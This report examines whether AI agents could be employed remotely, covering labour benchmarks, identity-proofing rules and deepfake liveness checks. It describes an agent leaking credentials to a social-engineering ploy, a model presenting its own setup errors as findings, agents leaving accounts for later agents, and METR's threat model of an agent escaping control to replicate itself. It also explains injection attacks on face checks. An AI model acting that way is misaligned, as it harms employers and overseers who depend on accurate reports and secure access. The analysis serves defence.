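3. It meets that standard and is better overall.

The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that three evaluators judge each project by majority vote, with 94.4% agreement.

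When Mazeika and colleagues published the index in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 the best rate was about six times as high:

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (best in July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

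Some accounts, including the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The percentages are consistent with this, since 35 successes out of 218 is 16.1% and 38 out of 240 is 15.8%. The evaluators apparently scored the other 22 projects later and accepted three of them.

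These scores also predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading public models in November 2026, so the best rate today is probably higher. Part of the improvement came from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a setup in which each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and another agent to criticise its drafts. An operator could provide the same conditions, so they don't make the test less realistic.

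An agent that fails 84% of its projects could still be employable, because that percentage is an average over many trades and no employer hires someone to do all of them. The index also includes little of the work a remote software engineer does. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, the programming of servers and databases, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their web platform. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index favours multimedia because evaluators have to be able to judge the work by looking or listening. Agents are weak at multimedia work, where they have to operate design software and notice when something looks wrong. According to the Center for AI Safety, current models finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours, but can't do some jobs that a person does quickly, such as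 transcribing music.

So the 15.8% probably understates how well an agent would do as a programmer, though it may overstate its performance as an employee. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with a client, and each brief contains all the information the agent needs. Employees often get incomplete instructions and have to find out the rest from colleagues, who may be unavailable.

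For software, the better evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, run the agent on the same tasks and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

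probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, in November 2026. They used new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

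Most managers would not accept an agent that succeeds only half the time, but models do better on shorter tasks. If *β* were 1, a value assumed only to show the shape of the curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 90% of three-hour tasks and 77% of eight-hour ones. An agent given a new eight-hour task every day would have about a 7% chance of getting through two working weeks without a failure. Human programmers also fail at tasks, and they usually get a chance to fix their mistakes.

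A time horizon is also a poor guide to work without a checkable answer. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer, so the idea of a time horizon fits that work badly.

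The research group Epoch AI tested agents on work closer to an office job, giving them its own employees' tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results as they would a colleague's work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if an employee had submitted it.

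In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models with a text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. But Hong and colleagues had to drop a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch has partly handed that job over to AI. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that the newest models still did not meet the employee standard.

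Epoch's standard is demanding, and its staff knew they were grading AI. A busy manager may accept work that Epoch's staff would have sent back, or may expect a new starter's drafts to need correcting. Employers who check work with software would be even easier to satisfy. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until its scores for older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was badly malformed, which the judge would have had to open the 3D file to detect.

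### Getting paid, and staying

Payment is simple if someone supplies a bank account, because the employer will deposit wages there regardless of who or what did the work. Without a person's help, the agent would have to pass the KYC check to open its own account.

Cass had a payment card and accounts from the start but earned nothing. The team asked it to run a business selling novelty mugs, and it designed a mug and launched an online shop without instructions. The team then threatened to shut it down and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9am. It emailed a newspaper's technology editor, pitched its mug to the Science Museum in London and posted on social media, but sold nothing. Finding customers is arguably harder than collecting a salary, so this is only loosely related to employment, but it shows that an agent can do all the visible parts of a job and produce no income.

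Another of the team's experiments is more relevant to keeping a job. They told Cass not to share anything sensitive with an engineer called George, who was really Fry using another phone number. George claimed that Cass was about to lose its memory and could get it back only by disclosing everything. Cass handed over its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website, according to one of the engineers. An agent that did this with an employer's passwords would probably lose the job within a week. People fall for similar tricks, and a different model might have refused, so Human Resources Director's account of one agent is a warning but doesn't measure how agents in general would behave.

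The operator can profit even if the job doesn't last for years. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) puts a software engineer's pay at $90,000 or more, which is $7,500 a month before tax. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project on the Remote Labor Index. An agent that used that much every working day would cost about $3,200 a month, leaving about $4,300 before tax for an operator who kept the whole salary. If half the salary went to someone who appeared on camera, as in the Nisos cell, the operator would be left with about $600 a month. The profit therefore depends heavily on the cost of computing, but most jobs would need less than $150 a day, and prices for a given level of ability are falling.

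Freelance projects look less profitable. If every attempt on the Remote Labor Index had used the full $150, each success would have cost about $950 in computing, more than the average project's price of $633. Actual spending was lower on at least some projects, so $950 is an upper limit. A payroll job is also more attractive for an unreliable agent because an employee gets paid until someone decides to fire them, while a freelancer gets paid only for work the client accepts.

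### Who would send an agent to work?

The easiest case to imagine is a real engineer who holds two or three remote jobs and has an agent do much of the work. Every document is authentic, the same person comes to every meeting, and the wages go to the right taxpayer. The engineer can also correct the agent's work before anyone else sees it, which Epoch's results suggest agents need. A manager might notice slow replies or clashing meetings, but there would be no false identity to find. Whether this counts as fraud depends on what each employment contract allows.

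A fraud ring already has most of what an agent lacks, and it could replace its freelancers with agents, perhaps gradually, once agents were cheaper or better. The developers at Ballena Azul already relied heavily on ChatGPT and still struggled. A ring that replaced them with a capable agent would lose little and might deliver better software.

An AI agent might also have no human operator. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in 2024, describes an agent that escapes human control, earns money, buys computing power and runs more copies of itself, which earn more money in turn. METR found no decisive barrier to this, but that is far from finding it likely. The agent would need every ability discussed so far and would have nobody to lend it a passport.

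Something slightly similar happened in the AISI incident. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents in the same tests and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. But the agents were still working on the task AISI had set rather than trying to earn a living, and the accounts lasted only until GitHub removed what the agents had left behind.

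Even a rogue agent that could pass a KYC check might not choose to get a job. A salary takes weeks to arrive, and the agent would have to deal with a manager, meetings and colleagues who may become suspicious. METR's example of how such an agent could pay for its computers was email fraud against businesses.

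## What do identity documents and database checks prove?

An AI agent has no birth certificate or passport, so to join a payroll it needs a legal identity that its operator has invented, stolen or rented. Document and database checks catch many invented identities but far fewer stolen ones. They catch hardly any rented ones, because everything the person renting out their identity shows the employer is genuine.

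### Three steps and three levels

The 2025 NIST guidelines, known as SP 800-63-4, are the current US standard for identity proofing. Federal agencies have to follow them, and private employers may choose to. Temoshok and colleagues describe three steps, which a specialist identity provider usually carries out:

1. Resolution: the provider collects documents and details until they point to a single person, since a name alone could fit thousands.
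2. Validation: the provider confirms that the documents are genuine and checks the details against a reliable record, such as a state's driving-licence database.
3. Verification: the provider ties the documents to the applicant, perhaps by comparing the applicant's face with the photograph, or by posting a code to the address on record and asking for it back.

The guidelines grade evidence by how carefully the issuer checked the person and how hard the evidence is to copy. A bank or mobile phone account counts as fair, a driving licence as strong, and a passport with a digitally signed chip as superior. There are three identity assurance levels (IALs):

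| Level | Evidence | Tie to the applicant | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece, which may be only fair | A returned code, a small bank payment, an account login or a face comparison | Remote or in person |
| IAL2 | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Stricter versions of the same methods, applied remotely to every document | Remote or in person |
| IAL3 | As for IAL2, plus a biometric sample that the provider keeps | A comparison of the face or another biometric, with a trained agent attending | In person only |

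IAL1 is meant to stop mass automated sign-ups, and an applicant can pass it without showing their face. According to NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, IAL2 still allows a code sent by post, which a relative or close associate could intercept. Only IAL3 requires someone to go to a physical location, which an AI agent can't do. A person who lends their identity could go, but once they had left a fingerprint or face image with the provider, they would struggle to claim that a thief had used their name.

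NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* allows automated document checks to accept up to 10% of fakes and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 applicants present forgeries, matching the 6% who admitted to interview impersonation in Gartner's survey. A check that only just met both limits would catch 54 forgeries and miss six, but it would also reject 94 genuine documents, so only about 36% of its rejections would be correct. Commercial products may do much better than the minimum, but forgers can learn from their failures, so NIST tells providers not to let rejected applicants work out which of their details were right.

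The 2025 revision also added rules on forged media. Ryan Galluzzo, one of its authors, told FedScoop that the drafts had already dealt with masks and pictures held up to the camera, but not with injection attacks, in which an attacker sends the software false video in place of the camera's. Providers must now look for signs that an image did not come from a real camera, and analyse every image and video for tampering. They must also test any automated detector on known forgeries and record how many it misses. During live video sessions, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face.

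These rules cover pictures of documents as well as faces. NIST acknowledges that every type of remote proofing is vulnerable to such attacks in some way, and that live capture and liveness checks can't stop all of them.

### What employers have to compare

Most private employers have never had to meet an identity assurance level (IAL). In the United States, they have to complete Form I-9. The employee shows either one document that proves both identity and the right to work, such as a US passport, or one document for each, such as a driving licence and a Social Security card. Employers that use E-Verify may examine these documents by video. Others have to examine them in person or through a representative, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains.

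The 2023 rule that opened the video route did not change the standard for examining documents, according to the Federal Register. A manager looking at a licence on a screen must therefore meet the same standard as one who can tilt the card and feel its surface. USCIS, the federal immigration agency that runs E-Verify, says in *Remote Examination of Documents* that new E-Verify users complete a tutorial that covers fraudulent documents. By comparison, NIST wants an identity provider's inspectors to have magnifiers and ultraviolet lights, and to pass an assessment every year.

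Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has become stricter about the remote examination procedure. Under its March 2026 policy, employers can be fined immediately for forgetting to tick the box for a remote examination or for examining documents remotely without being an active E-Verify participant, according to Morgan Lewis' *ICE Rewrites the Rules on Form I-9 Violations* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *DHS Expands E-Verify Status Change Report and Substantive I-9 Violations* puts the 2026 fines for such violations at $288 to $2,861 per form. Shen (2026), in *Request for ICE to Reconsider March 2026 Form I-9 Enforcement Policy Changes*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the changes effectively abolish the ten days in which well-meaning employers could correct paperwork errors.

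The government is also checking whether employers use E-Verify when they should. Betz and Mizell (2026) reported in *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown* that it flagged 1,579 federal contractors over possible gaps in November 2026 and set a deadline of 16 December. All this pressure is on employers to follow the procedure. An employer can be fined for failing to tick a box when hiring a real engineer, but it has probably complied if it follows every step and accepts a convincing forgery in good faith.

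In the UK, the right-to-work check depends on the worker. Most foreign workers give the employer a code that opens their Home Office record, and the employer compares the photograph there with the worker. British and Irish citizens with a current passport can instead use a certified digital identity provider, which checks the passport and matches it to their face. The employer must still make sure that the person who starts work is the one in the photograph. It may also check original documents by hand, including over live video if it holds the originals.

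| Check | Who or what compares what | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Form I-9 in person | Employer compares the document in hand with the person present | The document looks genuine and seems to fit the person |
| Form I-9 by video | Employer compares a copy, the document on camera and the face on screen | The same, but nobody has handled the document |
| E-Verify | Government system compares typed details with federal records; employer compares photographs for some documents | Somebody with those details exists and may work |
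| UK online check | Employer compares the Home Office photograph with the worker | The worker looks like someone who may work |
| UK digital check | Provider checks the passport and compares its photograph with the applicant's face | The passport appears genuine and the face fits it |

### Invented people

A database check should catch an invented identity because no record will match it, but an operator can look for work where nobody checks a database.

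In February 2026 GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code, published an analysis of a North Korean team that had created at least 135 synthetic identities, or invented people. The invented people supposedly lived in 11 countries, including Poland and the Philippines but most often Serbia. The team gave them fake passports and used automated accounts on professional networking sites to look for software work. Biometric Update's *GitHub reveals how North Korean hackers create synthetic identities to infiltrate businesses* wrongly credits the findings to GitHub, a rival site.

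The figure of 135 comes from a database that the team uploaded to GitLab by mistake in September 2024. Work on the project increased sharply over the next three months, so GitLab thinks the true number may have been much higher. The database also recorded whether each persona had passed identity verification, and just over 40% of the attempts had succeeded.

That rate is worrying, but the team was using the passports to get enhanced verification on networking sites, so it doesn't show how often fake workers pass an employer's checks. E-Verify would presumably have found no match for any of these personas, but it didn't apply to them, because they were presented as freelancers living abroad and US companies complete Form I-9 only for employees they hire to work in the United States. According to GitLab, the team used the personas to get into at least 48 private codebases. An invented Serbian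 identity may even be safer for this kind of work than a stolen American one, because a US client can't easily look up someone from Serbia.

A fraud ring that runs so many people tends to reuse accounts and documents. The security firm Group-IB followed up GitLab's findings and found the same email accounts, portfolio sites and supporting documents attached to several identities, in activity that continued until March 2026. An employer that compares applications may notice this even when each one looks fine separately. GitLab also recommends treating dead links to an applicant's professional profile or code as highly suspicious, because websites delete fake accounts when they find them. But honest people also let old websites lapse, so it is better to ask an applicant about a dead link than to reject them for it.

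### Why a stolen name passes

If an identity thief gives a real American's name, date of birth and Social Security number, E-Verify will normally report a match, because the record is real and the person it belongs to is allowed to work in the United States.

A photograph is harder to get around, because it is the one detail on the card that should match only the owner. GitLab describes one North Korean operator with at least 21 personas based on real people. For five of his eight US identities, he had put his own picture into stolen identity documents and left the other, valid details unchanged. Those details would match a database, and the photograph would match his face on the call. To expose him, an employer would need the issuer's original photograph, which E-Verify supplies for only some documents.

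An identity provider could also catch him by searching for his face under other names. NIST allows providers to compare a new applicant with everyone they have already enrolled, if no more than one search in 1,000 produces a false match and a person reviews each match before the provider refuses anyone. A provider that worked for many employers might find the same man under five names, even though each employer would see him only once.

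Background checks have the same weakness as database checks. The screening company searches court records, past employment and sometimes credit files for the name and number it has been given, and the report describes whoever they belong to. The effect on the odds that an applicant is an impostor is

odds after a clean report = odds before × (chance of a clean report for an impostor / chance of a clean report for an honest applicant)

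If impostors are as likely as honest applicants to get a clean report, a clean report doesn't change the likelihood that an applicant is an impostor. It may even count slightly against the applicant, because thieves can choose to steal the names of people with spotless records. Suppose that 90% of honest applicants get a clean report but 99% of impostors do. If 6% of all applicants are impostors, about 6.6% of those with clean reports will be. The report can still be informative if it conflicts with the applicant's story, for instance by showing that the named person already has a full-time job in another state. Otherwise, it is useful for its intended purpose of showing whether the owner of the name has a record that matters for the job.

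Asking personal questions doesn't help much either. Some companies used to confirm identity by asking about a previous address or an old loan, but Temoshok and colleagues prohibit using such questions to tie an identity to an applicant. The answers leak easily. The man with 21 personas, for example, had Florida's public voter register and personnel files on almost 8,000 employees of a large US hospitality company, including contact details and identity document numbers.

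The more useful defences involve the person whose name could be misused. NIST requires providers to check that the named person isn't dead. After a successful identity proofing, providers must also notify that person at a confirmed address or phone number and explain how to dispute it. If a thief has used a retired teacher's name, she gets a letter about a check she never took. This may be one of the cheapest protections against identity theft, but it fails if the thief controls her post. It also doesn't stop someone from renting out her own name, because she will throw the letter away.

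It is hard to tell how much identity checks have held these workers back. In March 2025 one North Korean operator, working from Moscow, discussed recruiting people in the US and UK to look after laptops. GitLab reports that he didn't require them to lend their names or attend meetings as well, and infers that location checks were a bigger obstacle than identity checks. That inference rests mainly on one man's correspondence and may be out of date. The FBI reported in October 2026 that North Koreans were paying more Americans to verify identities and appear on camera, which they would have less reason to do if identity checks were still easy to fool.

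### Signed documents

Holograms and raised lettering make a driving licence hard to counterfeit, but much of that protection is lost in a photograph. A passport chip or a mobile driving licence, which is a state licence held in a phone, works differently. The issuer turns the holder's details and portrait into a file, *m*, and signs it with a secret key that only the issuer has. Anyone can then test the signature with the issuer's public key:

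signature = Sign(secret key, *m*)

Verify(public key, *m*, signature) = valid or invalid

If a forger changes one digit of the birth date or swaps the portrait, *m* changes and the test fails. He can't sign the altered file without the secret key. Better image generators don't help him, because the test doesn't depend on image quality. The man with 21 personas could not have put his face into a signed file without invalidating the signature.

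The issuer can still mistakenly give a genuine credential to the wrong person. NIST tries to limit this by rating evidence as "superior" only if the issuer confirmed the person's physical existence at an attended enrolment.

A valid signature also doesn't show who is presenting the file. A digital wallet, an app that holds signed credentials, requires the holder to unlock it, for example with a PIN or fingerprint. For remote proofing at IAL2, NIST accepts the signed details plus the unlocking as proof of ownership, with no face comparison. A passport with a chip has no such step, so the provider has to link it to the applicant another way, usually by comparing the applicant's face with the signed portrait.

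Someone who rents out their identity can unlock their digital identity wallet when the employer asks, and every signature will be valid, but an AI agent can start work an hour later. In one respect, wallets make renting easier, because a person who has to appear on camera for a passport check may only need to tap their phone for a wallet check. They could also hand over the phone and PIN, but this would give the agent's operator access to everything else in the wallet, which might put some people off.

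Signed credentials are not yet a routine part of hiring. EU law requires every member state to offer a Digital Identity Wallet by the end of 2026. Using the wallet is voluntary, and the law forbids restricting access to the labour market for people who don't use one, so a European employer can't make it the only way to prove identity.

In the United States, only some states issue mobile driving licences. Galluzzo told FedScoop that their technical specifications were still changing late in the drafting of NIST's guidelines. The remote I-9 procedure is also designed around physical documents, which the employee copies and then holds up to a camera. The employer may judge even a chipped passport, the best evidence available, only from images, because the procedure doesn't require anyone to read the chip.

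### What the bank adds

An employer that pays wages into a bank account benefits from the bank's identity check. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, US banks must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. They must also verify the customer's identity, either before the account opens or within a reasonable time afterward. Account records also let investigators trace payments, which is how prosecutors could work out what each of the American helpers had earned.

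However, the bank's check is not fully independent of the employer's, because a customer often proves her identity to both with the same licence. One good forgery could therefore pass both checks. Identity checks can also rely on the bank's, since the NIST guidelines accept a bank account as fair evidence of identity partly because the bank has already checked its customer. A provider can pay a few cents into the account and ask the applicant for the exact amount. A correct answer shows that the applicant can see the account, but an operator who has the lender's online banking password could also answer correctly.

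The account may not be in the employee's name. In the United States, a bank can credit a direct deposit by account number alone, without comparing the name on the payroll with the name on the account. An employer that does compare them might catch an identity thief who has wages sent to an accomplice, but it won't catch someone who lends out their own identity, because that person's name is on both.

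Records that GitLab found from a North Korean cell in Beijing show how little trouble this can cause. The cell earned more than $1.64 million from software work between the start of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. Clients paid through online payment services, and members withdrew the money into Chinese bank accounts. Their files included images of Chinese resident identity cards, which people need to use Chinese banks. One card related to a North Korean outside the cell.

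## Can a camera check show that a living person is there?

A camera check can catch most fake faces of the kinds researchers have tested, but it can also reject many real people. Employers use these checks because an identity document can't show whether the applicant on the call is its owner, or a person at all. Most checks combine a liveness check with face matching, which compares the applicant's face with the photo on the document.

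### How software matches two faces

Face-matching software turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers, or embedding. Engineers train it on many photographs until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The software then calculates how similar two lists are. A common measure for two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

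The top line multiplies the lists item by item and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the length of each list, so that only the pattern of the numbers affects the score. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but in an example with two, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and any score above it counts as a match. A higher threshold lets fewer impostors through, but it also rejects more honest people whose passport photographs are ten years old.

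A high face-match score means only that two pictures look alike. A printed photograph of the passport's owner might match her passport very well, and so might a face swap, in which software replaces one person's face with another's in live video. Even a living person whose face matches the document can be the wrong person, as with the North Korean operator who had 21 personas.

Matching can also check that the face stays the same throughout a session. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the embedding of the first clear frame and compares the rest of the session with it. This could expose a change of face partway through, but not a false face used from the start.

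### Passive and active liveness checks

In a passive liveness check, software examines the video for signs of a fake without requiring the applicant to do anything. These signs include a seam where a false face meets real hair, or features that flicker between frames. Some detectors instead look for signs of life, such as natural blinking and the faint changes in skin colour with each heartbeat. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) argue in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* that better generators are making all these clues less reliable. Video calls also compress the picture, which can remove fine traces of fakery before a detector can examine them.

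An active check asks the applicant to do something within a few seconds, such as turn their head, smile or cover one eye. The system picks the actions at random, so a recording made in advance is unlikely to show the right ones. A live face swap can still follow the instructions, because the false face copies the movements of a real person. Firc and colleagues therefore use the requests mainly to make the face swap harder to produce. An unusual angle may cause visible errors, which a passive detector can then find.

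### Presentation and injection attacks

In a presentation attack, someone shows a real camera a false face, such as a photograph, a screen or a mask. Injection attacks skip the camera. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) locates them between image capture and image processing. Kévin Carta runs a testing laboratory and edits the European and international standards on injection.

Carta told an industry meeting that the best liveness systems easily recognise a face on a screen, which encourages attackers to bypass the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics warn in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* that an attacker who can inject false data into a system once can do it many times, whereas presentation attacks, such as showing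 the camera a face on a screen, mostly have to be carried out by hand. Injection would therefore suit an operator whose AI agent applies for hundreds of jobs.

Different standards cover the two kinds of attack:

| Attack | Standard | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | ISO/IEC 30107-3 | In force; current edition from 2023 |
| Injection | CEN/TS 18099 | In force in Europe; published in 2024 |
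| Injection | ISO/IEC 25456 | Working draft; publication planned for 2027 |

ISO/IEC 30107-3 explains how to test a product against presentation attacks and report its errors. Firc and colleagues note that it does not cover injection attacks. The current standard for those is *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), from the European standards body CEN. The British version, published by BSI under the same title, excludes presentation attacks, which the ISO standard covers, but requires laboratories to test whether a product accepts genuine users. An employer should therefore ask a supplier for results under both the ISO standard and the injection standard.

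Many suppliers may not have the injection test results yet. The international standard is still a working draft, according to ISO. The testing laboratory iBeta started offering tests against the European standard only in June 2026, as Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports.

Cameras could also sign their pictures cryptographically, much as a passport issuer signs the portrait on a chip. Biometric Update's experts consider this technically possible but don't expect it to become mandatory soon. Many ordinary webcams don't sign their pictures, so an employer that required it would have to send each applicant a camera that does.

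### The Brno study

In October 2026 Firc and colleagues, at Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic, published a test of their system against live injection attacks. They recruited three men and three women. Each volunteer recorded six sessions with their own face, then used two publicly available face-swap tools to record 12 with someone else's. This gave 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks, and the attacks used 24 borrowed identities.

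Volunteers began each session by sitting still for two seconds. The system then prompted them to perform five to nine actions, usually six, in random order. They had to turn or lean their heads, change expression, cover part of their faces or combine two actions.

The researchers measured how well a passive detector separated attacks from genuine sessions by its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session:

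AUC = P(score of an attack > score of a genuine session)

The detector's AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers sat still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over the requested actions. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The sessions make 2,592 pairs of one attack and one genuine session. The detector would score the genuine session as more likely to be an attack in about 316 of these pairs at an AUC of 0.878, and in about 31 at 0.988.

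The improvement doesn't seem to depend on any one volunteer, because leaving each out in turn gave results between 0.983 and 0.998. Some of the improvement may come from having more video to average, since the volunteers sat still for only two seconds.

The actions were not equally useful:

| What the volunteer did | AUC against tool A | AUC against tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Sat still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
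| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Covering the face gave worse results against tool B than sitting still. This was the only one of the eight differences from sitting still whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and with eight comparisons one such result could be a coincidence. Tool B may cope better with hands, but Firc and colleagues did not run the comparison that would show this. The result is still a reason not to rely on the popular test of passing a hand or an object in front of the face.

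Attacks also took longer. The median time to satisfy the system was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 4.0 with tool A and 3.6 with tool B. The delay was clearest when volunteers covered their faces, so asking for that action could still help detect tool B. But on its own, the average delay per session distinguished attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of only 0.732, and slow hotel Wi-Fi could easily delay an honest applicant by a second too.

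The full system combined two passive detectors with the face comparison and a time limit for each action. It accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

These rates are very uncertain. Even if every session were independent, four rejections out of 36 would be consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 26%. The sessions came from only six people, so the real uncertainty is greater. All six belonged to the same broad ethnic group, so the study can't show whether the system makes more mistakes with some groups than others. The researchers had set the system's thresholds using recordings of one person. The volunteers sat in good daylight at a fixed range of distances from the camera, while real applicants may be in a dim bedroom using an old laptop.

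The researchers also excluded sessions that timed out and didn't record how many there were. In real use, the system would reject anyone who ran out of time, so it may reject more than 11.1% of honest applicants and accept fewer than 2.8% of attackers.

In all 72 attacks, a living person was behind the false face, as there would be with a masked worker. An unattended AI agent would have to understand each request and generate a face that carried it out, without a person's movements to copy. The Brno results don't show whether such an agent would be easier or harder to catch.

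### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 10,000 applicants took a check with the Brno error rates, and every impostor used a face swap. The system would catch 97.2% of the impostors and wrongly flag 11.1% of the genuine applicants. The value of its alarms would depend on the base rate:

| Impostors among applicants | Caught | Missed | Genuine people flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
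| 1% | 97 | 3 | 1,099 | 8% |
| 6% | 583 | 17 | 1,043 | 36% |
| 12% | 1,166 | 34 | 977 | 54% |
| 20% | 1,944 | 56 | 888 | 69% |

The 6% row comes from Gartner's survey. The 12% row is based on an executive's investigation of his own company, which found that about 100 of 827 applications for a developer job used fake identities (Fortune, 2025). A start-up founder told Fortune (2025) that about 95% of the résumés he received came from North Koreans posing as Americans. If he was right, more than 99% of the alarms at his company would be correct. The same software could therefore be very useful to him but nearly useless to an employer that attracts few impostors.

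When impostors are rare, most of a defence's interventions can be wrong even if its false-alarm rate is low. Ho and colleagues give the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of genuine interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, only 8.3% of its interventions are correct. The AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

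A pass is more reliable than a failure. In the 1% example, only three of the roughly 8,800 people who pass are using a false face. An alarm should lead to a second look rather than a rejection. If all 1,196 flagged applicants repeated the check and errors on the two checks were independent, about 94 impostors and 122 genuine people would fail again, so 44% of the second alarms would be correct. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because an applicant with a poor webcam will still have it the second time.

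All these figures depend on the Brno error rates carrying over to real hiring, and they may not. An employer could get a better estimate of false rejections by trying a check on its existing remote staff before using it on applicants. The employer would still have to rely on outside tests to estimate what share of fakes the check catches.

### Unfamiliar fakes

Detectors learn from examples of fakes, so they tend to do worse on fakes from tools missing from those examples. Ho and colleagues cite recent tests in which detectors with strong benchmark results did substantially worse on current generators and real-world media. They want any supplier advertising 99% accuracy to state which generators it tested against, under what conditions and at what base rate. The detector in Brno had not been trained on either face-swap tool. On these unfamiliar fakes, it scored 0.878 while volunteers sat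 still, which is well above chance but too weak to use alone.

An employer without specialist software might paste a screenshot from an interview into a chatbot. In *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection*, Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with four general AI models and 100 pictures. Thirty were frames from videos in which software had swapped or reanimated a face. GPT-4o recognised 23 of these as fake, compared with nine for Claude Sonnet 4, three for Gemini 2.5 Flash and none for Grok 3.

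Gemini correctly identified 90% of the real pictures, largely because it tended to label everything real. Grok missed every face swap and recognised only two of ten professional studio portraits as real. These models are several generations old, and current ones may do much better. The test also used still images, which lack the flicker and awkward movement that can expose a false face in video.

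Another approach is to look for behaviour that face-swap software reproduces badly, such as gaze. People usually look at the other person's face more while listening than while speaking. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, 2025) recorded 47 volunteers in conversations averaging about 11 minutes. They made fake versions with two face-swap tools and estimated where on the screen each face seemed to be looking. Their detector reached 82% accuracy.

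That is promising for a new method, but not enough to justify rejecting anyone. The detector also needs information about what was on the applicant's screen during the call. An honest applicant who kept looking at notes might also have an unusual gaze. The volunteers in this study were chatting rather than trying to get a job.

### What interviewers notice

The evidence on how well interviewers spot live fakes is mostly anecdotal, like the Sydney recruiter's encounters with three avatars. Isao Echizen, an information security professor at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, thinks people can no longer reliably spot fakes with the naked eye. He says that asking someone to turn sideways or wave a hand used to expose fakes, but the technology is now too good for this to be dependable. The Brno result for covered faces partly supports his view, although turning the head still helped the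 software in that study.

Even an interviewer who notices something wrong may not act on it. Rebholz, the chief executive of an AI security start-up, interviewed a candidate who first tried to keep the camera off. When the picture appeared, the face was unnaturally smooth and the candidate's glasses seemed to reflect a green screen. Rebholz hesitated because he feared unfairly rejecting a real person, according to ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant*. The candidate also repeated Rebholz's public statements to him. Rebholz let the interview continue, and detection software confirmed only later that the video was synthetic, according to CybersecAsia.

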